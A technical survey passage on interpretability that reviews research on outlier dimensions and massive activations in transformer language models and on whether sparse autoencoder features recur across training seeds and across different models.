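Kovaleva, Kulshreshtha and colleagues (2021), in *BERT Busters*, looked for outliers in the weights of BERT, a 2018 language model from Google that fills in missing words. Each BERT layer ends with a LayerNorm, which multiplies every coordinate of the residual vector by a learned scale and adds a learned bias. A coordinate counts as an outlier if its scale and bias both lie at least three standard deviations from their average in at least half of the layers. Two of the 768 coordinates in BERT-base qualify, numbers 308 and 381. The cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary. Kovaleva and colleagues required only a third of the layers for the largest BERT model, and only two standard deviations for RoBERTa, a later variant of BERT.

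Elhage and colleagues looked at activations instead. In a typical layer of their 200-million-parameter model, 20 to 60 of the 1,280 coordinates exceeded 6 on at least one token. To avoid choosing a threshold, they also computed the kurtosis of the residual vector's entries. If the axes have no special status, the entries should look like draws from a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. If one coordinate out of 768 dwarfs all the others, the kurtosis is about 766. A random rotation would spread a value of 200 in that coordinate over all 768, leaving about 200/√768, or 7, in each, and the kurtosis would fall to about 3. Elhage and colleagues saw this drop when they rotated their model's activations.

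A third approach looks for single extreme values. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls an activation massive if it exceeds 100 and is about 1,000 times larger than the median in its layer. In LLaMA2-7B, an open model from Meta, the largest is around 2,500 and the median is 0.2. Massive activations occur in only two of this model's 4,096 coordinates, 1415 and 2533, and only at the first token and the first full stop or line break.

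These criteria can pick out different coordinates. Sun and colleagues also tested LLaMA2-7B with an older rule, which requires a coordinate to exceed 6 on at least 6 per cent of tokens and in a quarter of the layers. Ten coordinates passed, but not 1415 or 2533. In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention* (2026), Dewage, Pensky and colleagues searched the same model's attention weights for coordinates with unusually strong connections in at least three layers and found 54, including 2533. For multilingual BERT, Kovaleva and colleagues found three outliers in the weights, but *An Isotropy Analysis in the Multilingual BERT Embedding Space* (2021) found no major outlier in the average activations. Anyone comparing the outlier dimensions of two models therefore needs to use the same rule for both.

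### Why training produces them

The architecture gives no reason for large values to line up with single coordinates, but the Adam optimizer does. For each weight, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, and takes a step proportional to m/√v. If the gradient for two weights is (3, 1) at every step, then m is (3, 1), v is (9, 1), and the step points along (1, 1). In rotated coordinates with the first axis along the gradient, the gradient is (3.16, 0) and Adam's step points along (1, 0). Rotating that step back gives (0.95, 0.32), the direction of the original gradient. Adam's step therefore depends on the axes in which the weights are stored. Plain gradient descent (SGD) would take the same step in both cases.

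Elhage and colleagues ruled out other explanations and concluded that the Adam optimizer causes the outliers. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all coordinates alike did not remove them. The researchers then trained a model with a fixed random rotation between the residual stream and every layer, and it performed as well as the original. Its residual stream had no outliers, but they reappeared when the researchers rotated the vectors into the axes used by the layers' weights. When every layer had its own rotation, the outliers almost vanished, so layers apparently need common axes to build them up. A LessWrong follow-up, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, trained a 12-million-parameter model with SGD and found no privileged axes in its residual stream.

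Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *From Attention to Activation*, tested the explanation on GPT-2-type models with 130 million parameters. The average kurtosis was 140 with Adam, 70.5 with RMSProp (a related method that also scales each coordinate separately), 5.0 with SGD plus momentum and 3.2 with plain SGD. But SGD learns slowly. Even after eight times as many steps, the model trained with plain SGD had a perplexity of 33.4, against 26.6 for Adam. (Perplexity is the exponential of the average loss, so lower is better.)

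Their alternative, OrthoAdam, multiplies the gradient of each set of weights by a fixed random rotation matrix Q, computes Adam's averages and step in the rotated coordinates, and multiplies the step by Qᵀ to return it to the original coordinates. This reduced the kurtosis to 3.0 with a perplexity of 26.8, almost as good as Adam's.

OrthoAdam needed help, however. All the models just described also used a modified softmax, the function that turns attention scores into shares. The modified version adds 1 to the denominator, so that an idle head no longer has to put its attention on the first token. In longer training runs at the same size, Kaul and colleagues tested the two changes separately:

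| Softmax | Optimizer | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Adam | 514.9 | 141.5 | 22.9 |
| Modified | Adam | 175.4 | 144.2 | 22.7 |
| Ordinary | OrthoAdam | 446.4 | 20.2 | 23.1 |
| Modified | OrthoAdam | 10.1 | 7.3 | 22.8 |

In these models, OrthoAdam alone removed most of the outliers at ordinary tokens but left those at the first token, because idle heads still have to attend to something under ordinary softmax. In a model of the Llama 2 design, OrthoAdam alone did not noticeably change the outliers at either the first token or ordinary tokens. With both OrthoAdam and the modified softmax, the first-token kurtosis of a 1.4-billion-parameter model fell from 1,656.5 to 3.1, and its perplexity from 13.4 to 13.3.

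The normalization step also matters more than the earlier elimination suggests. When Kaul and colleagues kept OrthoAdam and the modified softmax but restored a separate learned scale for each coordinate, the kurtosis rose from 3.0 to 380.9. These scales can evidently produce outliers without ordinary Adam, although Elhage and colleagues found that Adam can also produce them when the scales are absent.

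Chavan, Lele and colleagues (2026), in *S2D*, likewise regard outliers as a by-product of the optimizer. They found larger outliers in SigLIP and SigLIP2 than in CLIP, an earlier and less extensively trained vision model. They measured inside the MLP blocks, and the three models differ in more than training length, so this is weaker evidence about the residual stream. The OrthoAdam models are better evidence that models don't need outliers, because they predict text equally well without them. A finding about outlier dimensions thus depends on the training recipe and could fail to carry over to a model of the same size and ability trained differently.

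### What happens when researchers disable them

Kovaleva and colleagues set the LayerNorm scale and bias of each outlier dimension to zero in every layer. In BERT-base this changes 48 of 110 million parameters, or 0.00004 per cent, and it forces the two coordinates to zero at every token. The loss on filling in missing words rose sharply, while disabling the same number of random coordinates had almost no effect:

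| Model | Outlier dimensions | Loss before | Random coordinates disabled | Outliers disabled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-small | 2 | 2.26 | 2.28 | 2.93 |
| BERT-base | 2 | 2.30 | 2.31 | 4.53 |
| BERT-large | 3 | 2.28 | 2.29 | 5.49 |
| Multilingual BERT | 3 | 1.93 | 1.96 | 6.92 |
| RoBERTa | 2 | 1.99 | 2.00 | 7.85 |

One test sentence was "Ghostbusters was [released] on June 8", with the bracketed word hidden. RoBERTa still predicted "released" with two random coordinates disabled, but it predicted "never" with its two outlier coordinates disabled.

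Other designs gave mixed results. Disabling two dimensions raised the loss from 4.8 to 8.1 in ELECTRA and from 5.2 to 8.4 in XLNet. In GPT-2 large, disabling one dimension raised the loss only from 3.0 to 3.2, but disabling six raised the perplexity more than 300-fold. Kovaleva and colleagues attribute GPT-2's resilience to its size, but the intervention was also different. GPT-2 has no LayerNorm at the end of a layer, so they zeroed the MLP weights that write to the chosen coordinate. The token embedding and the attention heads could still write to it, so the coordinate did not become zero.

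Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, repeated the BERT experiment and looked for the cause of the damage. After fine-tuning (further training on a specific task), BERT-base had 84.5 per cent accuracy on MNLI, a standard test of judging whether one sentence follows from another. Without the two outliers, accuracy fell to 58.4 per cent. They found that the size of an outlier coordinate at a token correlates with how often that token occurs in the training text. With the outliers disabled, BERT predicted common tokens too often and rare ones too seldom. Its attention heads also lost their tendency to attend to punctuation and to the special tokens that mark the beginning and end of a text.

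To test whether token frequency causes the outliers, Puccetti and colleagues trained three copies of BERT-medium from the same starting weights on differently prepared text. Disabling the main outlier cut accuracy on MNLI from 79.6 to 66.9 per cent in one copy and from 79.2 to 47.4 per cent in another. For the third copy, they replaced many common tokens with rare ones, which flattened the frequency distribution. Disabling either of its outliers lowered accuracy by at most 2.4 points. The replacements also made this copy worse overall (76.8 per cent), and they acknowledge that its outliers may matter less partly because it learned less. They also found outliers in a vision transformer, where disabling two lowered accuracy on 100 kinds of image from 92.5 to 84.9 per cent, but none in models of proteins or audio. They suggest that the last two lack outliers because their vocabularies are small.

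### Zero compared with the average

All these experiments set a coordinate to zero. Sun and colleagues compared zeroing massive activations with mean ablation, which replaced them with their averages over 100 other texts. They intervened once, in the layer where the massive activations first appear.

| | Perplexity, LLaMA2-7B | Accuracy, LLaMA2-7B | Perplexity, LLaMA2-13B | Accuracy, LLaMA2-13B |
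|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 5.47 | 68.95% | 4.88 | 71.94% |
| Set to zero | infinite | 36.75% | 5,729 | 37.50% |
| Set to average | 5.47 | 68.94% | 4.88 | 71.92% |

Zeroing the massive activations in LLaMA2-7B, at most four numbers per text, ruins the model's performance, but replacing them with their averages has no measurable effect. Their values hardly vary between texts. The largest one in LLaMA2-13B averages −1,277.5 with a standard deviation of 14.6. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations work as constant biases, which mainly serve to draw attention to the tokens that carry them. The near-constant neurons that Yavuz zeroed in Qwen3 behaved similarly, on a much smaller scale.

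Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025), in *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, extended the comparison to more than a dozen models. Setting massive activations to their averages was almost always harmless, but the effect of setting them to zero varied widely. Zeroing them raised perplexity on Wikipedia text from 4.99 to about 26 million in Mistral-7B and from 10.89 to 109.65 in Falcon-7B, but changed it by no more than half a per cent in GPT-2, Phi-2 and OPT-6.7B. The effect also differed within one family, with perplexity rising from 8.05 to 101.73 in Gemma-2-2B but only from 6.38 to 7.09 in Gemma-2-9B.

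Owen and colleagues found no reliable way to predict which models would collapse. Collapse was somewhat more common in models where massive activations appear suddenly in an early layer and then stay constant. In models where these activations build up over many layers, later layers may restore what the researcher removed. Even the weakest claim of transfer, that zeroing the matched unit also does damage, would therefore have failed for many pairs of these models. However, no two of these models differ only in their random seed, and models that do may well agree more closely.

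The comparison between setting values to zero and setting them to their average was made on massive activations, and its result may not hold for outlier dimensions in general. BERT's outliers are large at nearly all tokens and vary with token frequency, so setting them to their averages could remove information. Neither Kovaleva and colleagues nor Puccetti and colleagues report testing this.

### What stays the same

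Within one model, outliers stay largely on the same coordinates. Dewage and colleagues found that attention writes to coordinate 1512 of LLaMA2-7B with unusually large weights in all 32 layers, and to coordinate 588 of RoBERTa in all 12. Coordinate 588 is also one of the two that Puccetti and colleagues identified in RoBERTa from its LayerNorm weights. In *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026), a single coordinate was the largest outlier in 54 per cent of the layers of a 160-million-parameter model and in 92 per cent of those of a larger one. When the model was given a separate, protected channel, a second, weaker outlier formed at the same coordinate in that channel during training.

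Neurons have no equivalent of this stability, since each neuron belongs to a single layer. The stability is also unsurprising, because a large value stays in the residual stream until a later layer cancels it.

Fine-tuning mostly preserves the coordinate as well. *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* (2023) found that some dimensions of GPT-2 and RoBERTa were outliers after fine-tuning, whichever task and random seed were used. But all the runs for each model started from the same pretrained weights. BERT's four most common outlier dimensions were also outliers in DistilBERT, a smaller model initialized from BERT's weights.

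Across separate training runs, the coordinate changes:

| Design | Training run | Outlier dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-base | Standard public version | 308, 381 |
| BERT-base | MultiBERTs, seed 1 | 218, 674 |
| BERT-medium | Standard public version | 400, 427 |
| BERT-medium | Kovaleva and colleagues' own | 417 |
| BERT-medium | Puccetti and colleagues, text split into sentences | 281, 378 |
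| BERT-medium | Puccetti and colleagues, text split into long chunks | 378 |
| BERT-medium | Puccetti and colleagues, scrambled text | 353, 362 |

MultiBERTs is a set of BERT models that Google trained from different seeds. Kovaleva and colleagues also noticed that two public versions of BERT-base have outliers in different places and with opposite signs.

Most of the runs in the table also differ in their text or length of training, so *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026) provides a cleaner comparison. With the same design and data, the dominant coordinate in a 51-million-parameter model was 207 under one seed and 263 under another. No two of the three Pythia-410m seeds shared a top-three coordinate. If each run's top three were random picks from the model's 1,024 coordinates, the chance of no overlap between any two runs would be about 97 per cent, so the result is what chance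 would give. Adam favours the coordinate axes over other directions but treats all the axes alike, so no particular coordinate should be more likely to become dominant.

The outlier coordinates seem to become fixed early in each training run. In the 51-million-parameter model, the largest value moved from coordinate 221 to 308 and then to 207, where it stayed from about step 5,000. The starting weights may influence which coordinates become outliers. All three runs by Puccetti and colleagues began from identical weights, and two of them share coordinate 378 as an outlier. If the outliers in each run were drawn at random from 512 coordinates, the chance of such an overlap would be 0.4 per cent. The third run ended up with different outliers, so the training text matters too.

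The presence of such dimensions and their general role recur across seeds. Both BERT-base models in the table have two, and in both, one does more damage on MNLI than the other. But in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, the number of coordinates involved ranged from one to three across seeds, and the layer where the massive activation arises and the token that carries it also changed. Owen and colleagues found massive activations in OLMo-7B but none in its successor, OLMo-2-7B. Chavan and colleagues cite earlier work as evidence that outlier patterns persist across training runs. This is plausible for the existence of outliers, but the seed comparisons rule it out for their position.

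### Whether they carry information about the task

*Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* argues that outliers are more than constants. Fine-tuning GPT-2 made the values in its outlier dimensions vary more between inputs and lowered their average, the opposite of what one would expect if these dimensions only supplied a fixed bias.

The ablations in BERT give this view some support. Puccetti and colleagues disabled each outlier separately after fine-tuning and averaged the scores over five runs:

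| | Full model | Without 308 | Without 381 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical acceptability (CoLA) | 56.9 | 47.3 | 33.8 |
| Sentence similarity (STS-B) | 89.0 | 56.9 | 78.1 |

Disabling coordinate 381 hurts grammar judgments more than disabling 308 does, while the reverse holds for judging whether two sentences mean the same thing. Kovaleva and colleagues had already found this pattern. It suggests that the damage is not just general, since in that case disabling one of the two coordinates should hurt both tasks more.

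But zeroing an outlier removes both its usual level and any information it carries about the sentence. The grammar classifier may depend on the usual level of 381 and the similarity classifier on that of 308, even if neither level carries information about the particular sentence. One could test this by setting each outlier to its average in the fine-tuned models and checking whether the difference between the tasks remains. Kovaleva and colleagues also disabled both outliers before fine-tuning, and the resulting models lost only 0.7 to 2.9 points, depending on the task, so fine-tuning can make up for nearly all of what the outliers contribute.

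Each view is probably right about a different kind of outlier. Massive activations at the first token are close to constant in ordinary pretrained models. Outlier dimensions that are large at most tokens carry at least some information about token frequency, and fine-tuning may add information about the task.

### What a match between outlier dimensions would predict

Massive activations are easy to match across models by correlation, but the match is nearly worthless because the correlation depends almost entirely on one spike. If a coordinate is close to −1,300 at the first token of every text and within 1 of zero everywhere else, its correlation with any other coordinate that spikes at the first token is close to 1 or −1, in the same model or in another. LLaMA2-13B has two such coordinates, 2100 and 4743, and a researcher could not use correlation to determine which of them corresponds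 to a given coordinate in a second copy. Leaving out the first token would remove the spike, but the spike is the activation that the researcher wants to study.

The effects of zeroing the matched coordinates could also agree from prompt to prompt only because both copies of a model already found the same prompts easier. Suppose zeroing them reduces two copies of GPT-2 to guessing evenly among the 50,257 tokens in the vocabulary, which gives a loss of 10.8. On two prompts, copy A originally has losses of 2.0 and 5.0, and copy B has losses of 2.2 and 5.3. The loss then rises by 8.8 and 5.8 in A and by 8.6 and 5.5 in B. By Li's measure of error, where 0 is perfect and 0.25 is still a pass, A's results predict B's with an error of about 0.001. Any intervention that wrecked both copies would produce similar agreement, so a proper control would be an unrelated intervention that does equal damage.

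Mean ablation removes this false agreement but leaves almost nothing to predict. If setting a massive activation to its average changes nothing on any prompt, the effects don't differ between prompts. Only a general fact carries over, which is that many of these models keep a large constant at the first token and attention depends on it. This is useful to know before compressing a model or choosing a kind of ablation, but it would not help anyone find out how a second network completes "The Colosseum is in". Outlier dimensions that vary between tokens are more promising candidates, but researchers would still have to establish which coordinate in one copy corresponds to which in another.

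Large constants can also interfere with the search for other shared units. According to *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), they create one dominant component in a model's activations, and sparse autoencoders trained separately on the same model reconstruct that component with different features. Those features can rank among the most important in each dictionary, so comparing the top features may make two dictionaries look different when both represent the same constant.

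## Dictionary features as the unit

Neurons and outlier dimensions are coordinates that a network already has, while dictionary features are directions that researchers find by training a second network, a sparse autoencoder (SAE), on the first one's activations. A feature can lie at an angle to every neuron, so it may have one meaning where a neuron mixes several. But SAE training depends on a random seed, so a feature from one run may be missing from the next even though the model being studied hasn't changed.

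### How a sparse autoencoder builds its dictionary

For an activation vector h, an SAE computes

z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc)

ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec

The first line, the encoder, gives every feature an activation, and σ sets most of them to zero. The second line, the decoder, multiplies each active feature's direction by its activation, then adds the results and a constant to get ĥ. Column i of W_dec is the direction of feature i, usually scaled to length 1. Training makes ĥ as close to h as possible.

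The sparsity rule matters because a large dictionary offers many ways to write the same vector. Suppose h is (1.2, 1.6) and the dictionary has three directions, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Then h is 1.2 times the first direction plus 1.6 times the second, but it is also 2 times the third. A TopK SAE keeps only the k largest activations for each input, so with k = 1 it has to use the third direction. An older type uses ReLU and an L1 penalty on the sum of the activations. That sum is 2.8 for the first solution and 2 for the second, so the penalty also favours the third direction. To ablate that feature, a researcher subtracts 2 × (0.6, 0.8) from h and runs the later layers on the result.

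Such directions might suit transfer better than neurons for two reasons. First, a dictionary can have many more entries than a layer has neurons, so features that share a neuron under superposition can each have their own entry. For example, the neuron for digits and chemical names has a counterpart that fires on digits and Portuguese words. If an SAE on each model separated the digits from the rest, a researcher could compare the two digit features without the triggers the neurons don't share. Second, SAEs also work on the residual stream, where single coordinates have no counterparts in the other network.

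These advantages are less certain than they sound. In the circuits of Arora and colleagues, dictionary features did no better than neurons. An SAE also learns to reconstruct activations rather than to find what the model uses. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) compared ordinary SAEs on GPT-2 small with SAEs trained to preserve the model's output. For about the same increase in loss, the ordinary SAE needed 69 active features per token, while the output-trained SAE needed 28. Many of the ordinary SAE's features therefore seem to matter little for the prediction. However, training on the output alone did not make the features consistent across SAE seeds.

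### Retraining the dictionary on one model

Researchers have used two tests of whether features recur. One retrains the SAE on the same model, and the other compares the features of SAEs trained on different models. If retraining on the same model changes the features, a mismatch in the second test may come from the SAEs rather than from a difference between the models.

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, ran the first test. They trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the seed for the starting weights. Because both dictionaries describe the same vectors, the researchers could compare features by the cosine similarity of their directions. They paired the features one to one to maximize the average cosine similarity, once using the decoder directions and once using the encoder directions. A feature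 counts as shared if both pairings give it the same partner and both cosine similarities are at least 0.7.

Two SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on the same MLP block of Llama 3 8B from different random seeds, shared only 30 per cent of their features. Two SAEs with 32,768 features, trained on the sixth MLP block of Pythia-160M, shared 42 per cent. Paulo and Belrose attribute the differences between seeds to the many local optima in the SAE's loss, which lead different starting points to different solutions.

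They then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia-160M. About 35 per cent of the features in one SAE had no match in any of the other eight. If every feature had an independent 42 per cent chance of a match in each of the other SAEs, only about 1 per cent would have remained unmatched (0.58⁸ = 0.013). Some features must therefore recur in nearly every run and others in hardly any. Frequently active features tended to recur, although many unmatched ones were also active quite often.

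A feature with a clear meaning may not recur in another SAE. One feature in Pythia-160M responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and this description identified its inputs well. Its assigned partner in the second SAE had an alignment of only 0.10 with it and seemed to respond to characters inside longer words. A finding about what the first feature does could therefore not have been applied to any feature in the second SAE.

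The share of matching features also depends on the SAE. Paulo and Belrose found less overlap in larger dictionaries and in those with more active features per token, and more overlap after longer training or with an L1 penalty. They mention earlier work on GPT-2 that found more than 90 per cent of features shared, though that work used ReLU SAEs. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found much less overlap on Gemma 3 and Llama models with and without some of their weights removed. Between 1.1 and 3.9 per cent of features were mutual nearest neighbours with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

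Short training may be one reason for such low figures. According to *Reconstruction Converges Before Decoder Reproducibility in Sparse Autoencoders*, an SAE trained on limited data can look fully trained by its reconstruction error even though its directions match those of another seed hardly better than random dictionaries would. Researchers who want to compare dictionaries therefore can't rely on reconstruction error to decide when to stop training.

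### Stable and unstable features

*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026), the largest study of SAE seeds, estimated how likely each feature is to reappear in an SAE trained with a different seed. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 at layer 7. Each SAE had 16,384 features, of which 64 could be active per token. Again, the SAEs all saw the same activations in the same order. For each feature in one SAE, they counted how many of the other 95 SAEs contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. A feature with a match in 76 of the 95 has a reappearance rate of 0.80.

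The average rate was about 0.75. As many as 52 per cent of the features were stable, meaning that they reappeared in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and 10 per cent were unstable, with a match in at most 5 per cent. Training for longer reduced the unstable share only to a plateau of about 8 per cent. The type of SAE made more difference:

| SAE type | Active features per token | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
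|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 62 | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| TopK | 32 | 86.2% | 61.9% | 5.3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |
| TopK | 80 | 90.2% | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| JumpReLU | 93 | 90.2% | 60.2% | 3.8% |

The ReLU dictionary is the most stable but reconstructs the activations least accurately. In the TopK dictionaries, allowing more active features improves the reconstruction but lowers stability, as Paulo and Belrose also found. A more stable dictionary isn't always less accurate, though. JumpReLU, which learns a separate threshold for each feature, explains as much variance as the last TopK dictionary and has a third as many unstable features.

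Stable features fired on 0.44 per cent of tokens on average, and unstable ones on 0.18 per cent. Automatic descriptions mentioned substrings for 39 per cent of unstable features and 11 per cent of stable ones. Descriptions of stable features more often referred to phrases. GPT-5 predicted from the description alone whether a feature was stable, with 88 per cent accuracy. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the procedure on a GPT-2 with random, untrained weights, the stable share fell sharply, but automatic descriptions of its features could still score highly. A good description therefore doesn't remove the need to check a second seed.

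To find out which features matter to the model, they removed randomly chosen features from the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much variance it still explained. They also put the reduced reconstruction back into GPT-2 and measured the loss. They compared removing N stable features with removing 4N unstable ones, because unstable features are less active. Removing the unstable features changed both measures only slightly, while removing the stable ones worsened both far more.

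This comparison is better controlled than the zeroing of recurring and non-recurring neurons in GPT-2 small. At the average firing rates, 4N unstable features are together active about 1.6 times as often as N stable ones, so the rarity of unstable features can't explain their weak effect. But removing whole groups of features or neurons does not test whether a matched pair has the same effect on a given prompt.

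### What unstable features have in common

An unstable feature may be missing from a second dictionary even if it represents the same part of the activation space. For example, one SAE might learn three features with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), while a second SAE might learn (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3) and (2/3, −1/3, 2/3). The directions in each set are perpendicular to one another, and both sets span the same three dimensions. But the highest cosine between a direction in one set and a direction in the other is 0.67, so no feature has a match at a threshold of 0.7.

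For each SAE trained on GPT-2, Gerasimov and colleagues calculated the few directions that best summarize the unstable features. The directions from one seed fitted another seed's unstable features nearly as well as that seed's own directions did. The unstable features also occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, about 59 to 65 per cent of those available compared with 80 to 81 per cent. The subspace (the set of directions as a whole) therefore recurs across seeds, although the individual features in it do not.

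Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect in artificial data with 100 known features in 32 dimensions. Eighty features had unrelated directions, and the other 20 lay in one plane. SAEs from different seeds recovered nearly all of the 80, but the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They present this as one mechanism that can make features unstable, and caution that it may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

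Two dictionaries can span the same subspace without ablations carrying over from one to the other. The activation vector (1, 0, 0) uses only the first feature of the first set above. To write it in the second set, an SAE would need activations of 2/3, −1/3 and 2/3, but SAE activations can't be negative. Without the negative term, the reconstruction is (0.89, 0.22, 0.22). This includes small amounts of the other two original features, so ablating the second dictionary's features would remove those as well.

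Li's experiments on image models suggest that this matters in practice. For each feature in one SAE, Li fitted the best weighted sum of all the features in a second SAE, then removed that sum from the activations. Some features had only a weak single match, with a decoder or encoder cosine of 0.7 or below. The three settings had 544, 1,222 and 2,048 such cases, and the fitted sum passed the output test (an error of at most 0.25) for no more than 11 in any setting. These features may be unstable for a different reason than those in GPT-2, but even a combination of the second SAE's features could not replace most of them.

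### Whether matched features have matching effects

Li's results for strong matches are more encouraging. A match is strong if both cosines are above 0.7, which is close to Paulo and Belrose's criterion for a shared feature. Of the strong matches, 59 per cent passed the output test at layer 6 of DINOv2, an image model, and 79 per cent passed at layer 11 of SigLIP, another image model. At layer 11 of DINOv2, with a dictionary half as large, 89 per cent passed. No weak match passed in any of these three settings.

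Results differed between the settings largely because the number of strong matches did. At layer 6 of DINOv2, where 552 features were active at each image position, only 512 of 2,560 pairs were strong, whereas the smaller dictionary, with 76 active features, had 2,016 strong pairs. Li also made a copy of each SAE that kept all the decoder directions but reassigned the encoder rows, so that each feature activated at the wrong times. Every pair had a decoder cosine of 1, but none of 640 pairs passed.

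The choice of SAE can also change what an ablation seems to show. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, studied features that fire on a single vocabulary item, across six models and three families of SAEs. Deleting such a feature lowered the model's logit for its token in 178 of 208 combinations of layer and condition. But results differed more between SAE families than between SAEs of different sizes within a family. With LlamaScope, the token returned to within twice its earlier rank 96 to 98 per cent of the time, which suggests that other components could stand in for the deleted feature. The effects were more lasting with the other two families. Someone who compared a LlamaScope feature in one model with a feature from another family in a second model might therefore mistake a difference between the SAE families for a difference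 between the models.

A feature can also recur reliably without causing the behaviour that a researcher associates with it. In *Variant-specific crosscoder features are seed-stable but not detectably task-causal*, Fujisawa and Kondo trained crosscoders, which are SAEs with one dictionary for two models, on Qwen3-4B and a version of it with further training on mathematics. Some features specific to one version reappeared under other seeds. But when Fujisawa and Kondo ablated these features in 100 paired tests, they could not detect a more specific effect on the task than that of random changes of the same size.

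Gerasimov and colleagues cite an anonymous 2026 submission, *Benchmarking cross-seed feature correspondence in sparse autoencoders*, that compares methods of matching features across SAE seeds. The methods include cosines and optimal transport, which spreads a feature's match over several others. The benchmark tests the matches by their ablation effects and by substituting one feature for another, which is the right kind of criterion for causal transfer, but Gerasimov and colleagues mention none of its results. Like Li's test, it concerns different SAE seeds, so it can't show whether a finding would survive retraining the model itself.

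### One dictionary for several models

A researcher can't directly compare feature directions between models, because their residual streams use different coordinate frames. The forum post *Features of SAEs are universal* applies an SAE from one Pythia model to copies trained from other seeds. At most layers, the reconstruction was worse than always returning the average activation. The post reports that rotating a copy's activations before applying the SAE solves this problem.

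The alternative is to compare when features are active. From 2024 on, researchers paired features from SAEs on different language models by correlating their activations, and found significant similarities between the paired feature spaces. Gurnee and colleagues match neurons in much the same way. But Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) note in *SharedSAE* that pairing features this way needs models with the same tokenizer and finds pairs for only a minority of features. Their method, SharedSAE, avoids matching by training one dictionary on several models.

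The dictionary covers four base models with 1 to 2 billion parameters: Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. These models come from different developers and split text into different tokens, so a program first finds the places where all four have processed the same stretch of text. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but feature 500 is meant to represent the same thing in all four. At each place, the encoders score all 32,768 features, and the sum of the models' normalized scores determines which 128 features all four use. In half of the training steps, only one randomly chosen model's scores determine the selection, so that the dictionary also works with a single model. Each decoder learns to reconstruct its own model's activations both from that model's feature activations and from those of the other models.

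SharedSAE explains 96.6 per cent as much variance as separate SAEs do, and its features mostly have the same meaning across models. Ognev and colleagues generated a separate description of 90 features from each model's strongest activations, and 88 had the same concept in all four models.

To test whether the same feature has the same causal effect in each model, they took 280 features and added each one's direction to the activations of each model, at four times its usual strong value. They then ranked the vocabulary by how much each token's logit rose on average, and compared the top 30 tokens between models. The median overlap was 0.19, or roughly 6 to 10 tokens out of 30 depending on how overlap is calculated, against 0.00 for mismatched features. This is a lower bound on how similar the effects are, because only identical strings count as matches. For example, a feature for geological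 layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and the equivalent Chinese words in Qwen.

The result supports the claim that matched features have the same kind of effect. It doesn't test prediction on individual inputs, because Ognev and colleagues averaged the effects over texts before comparing them. They also added the feature at an unusually high strength, which could have a different effect from removing the feature where it occurs naturally.

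In a second experiment, Ognev and colleagues steered the models by adding a feature's direction at every position while the model wrote. They chose 12 features, let each model continue 16 prompts, and had language models judge the texts without telling them which feature, if any, had been added. At a feature's natural strong value, the share of texts containing the feature's concept rose by 16 to 22 percentage points, depending on the model. At twice that value, it rose by 30 to 42 points, but the texts became noticeably less coherent. Random features of the same strength changed the share by no more than 4 points.

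Topic features worked best. At the doubled strength, the features for geological layers and for text in capitals steered all four models, and those for religion, war reporting and nutrition steered three. Features that detect particular tokens or positions, such as month names and the years in citations, never steered any model at any strength. A feature that detects "March" in the text does not necessarily make the model write "March". However, Cho and colleagues found, in other models and with other SAEs, that deleting a single-token feature usually lowers the logit of that token. Whether a token detector appears to have an effect may depend on whether one adds or removes it, so a test of transfer has to use the same intervention in both networks.

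Feature descriptions carried over between models much better than causal effects did. For 100 features, Ognev and colleagues scored each description in every model and correlated the scores between models. Scores for how clearly a description picks out the feature's inputs correlated at 0.91 to 0.93. Scores for faithfulness, which measures whether intervening on the feature produces the described behaviour, correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46, so one model's faithfulness scores account for 14 to 21 per cent of the variance in another's. Noise in the scores may explain part of the gap, but Ognev and colleagues conclude that causal equivalence of single features is not established.

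### How far joint training builds in the match

Some of the agreement in SharedSAE comes from its training, which requires the models to select the same features and each decoder to work with the other models' activations. High correlations between "the same" feature in two models are therefore not independent evidence that the models would have developed matching features without these requirements.

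In an earlier version of the setup, Ognev and colleagues removed the requirement to reconstruct one model from another's features. The median correlation between models fell from 0.87 to 0.70, and the median number of a feature's 50 strongest positions that the models shared fell from 20 to 10. So this requirement accounts for part of the agreement. The experiment can't show how much agreement would remain without any pressure to agree, because the setup still selected features jointly for the models.

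Ognev and colleagues also trained the dictionary on three of the models, froze it, and gave the fourth a new encoder and decoder. The fourth model's features correlated with those of the others as well as if it had been included from the start, with a median of 0.79. Its encoder was again trained to match the other three models' selections, so the match did not arise unprompted. But the evaluation used new text, and an encoder does little more than take a weighted sum of a model's activations, so the result is good evidence that the fourth model contains the same information in an easily readable form. For the dictionary trained on all four models, they also measured the correlation on Wikipedia articles, which were not in its training text, and it was still fairly high, at 0.72.

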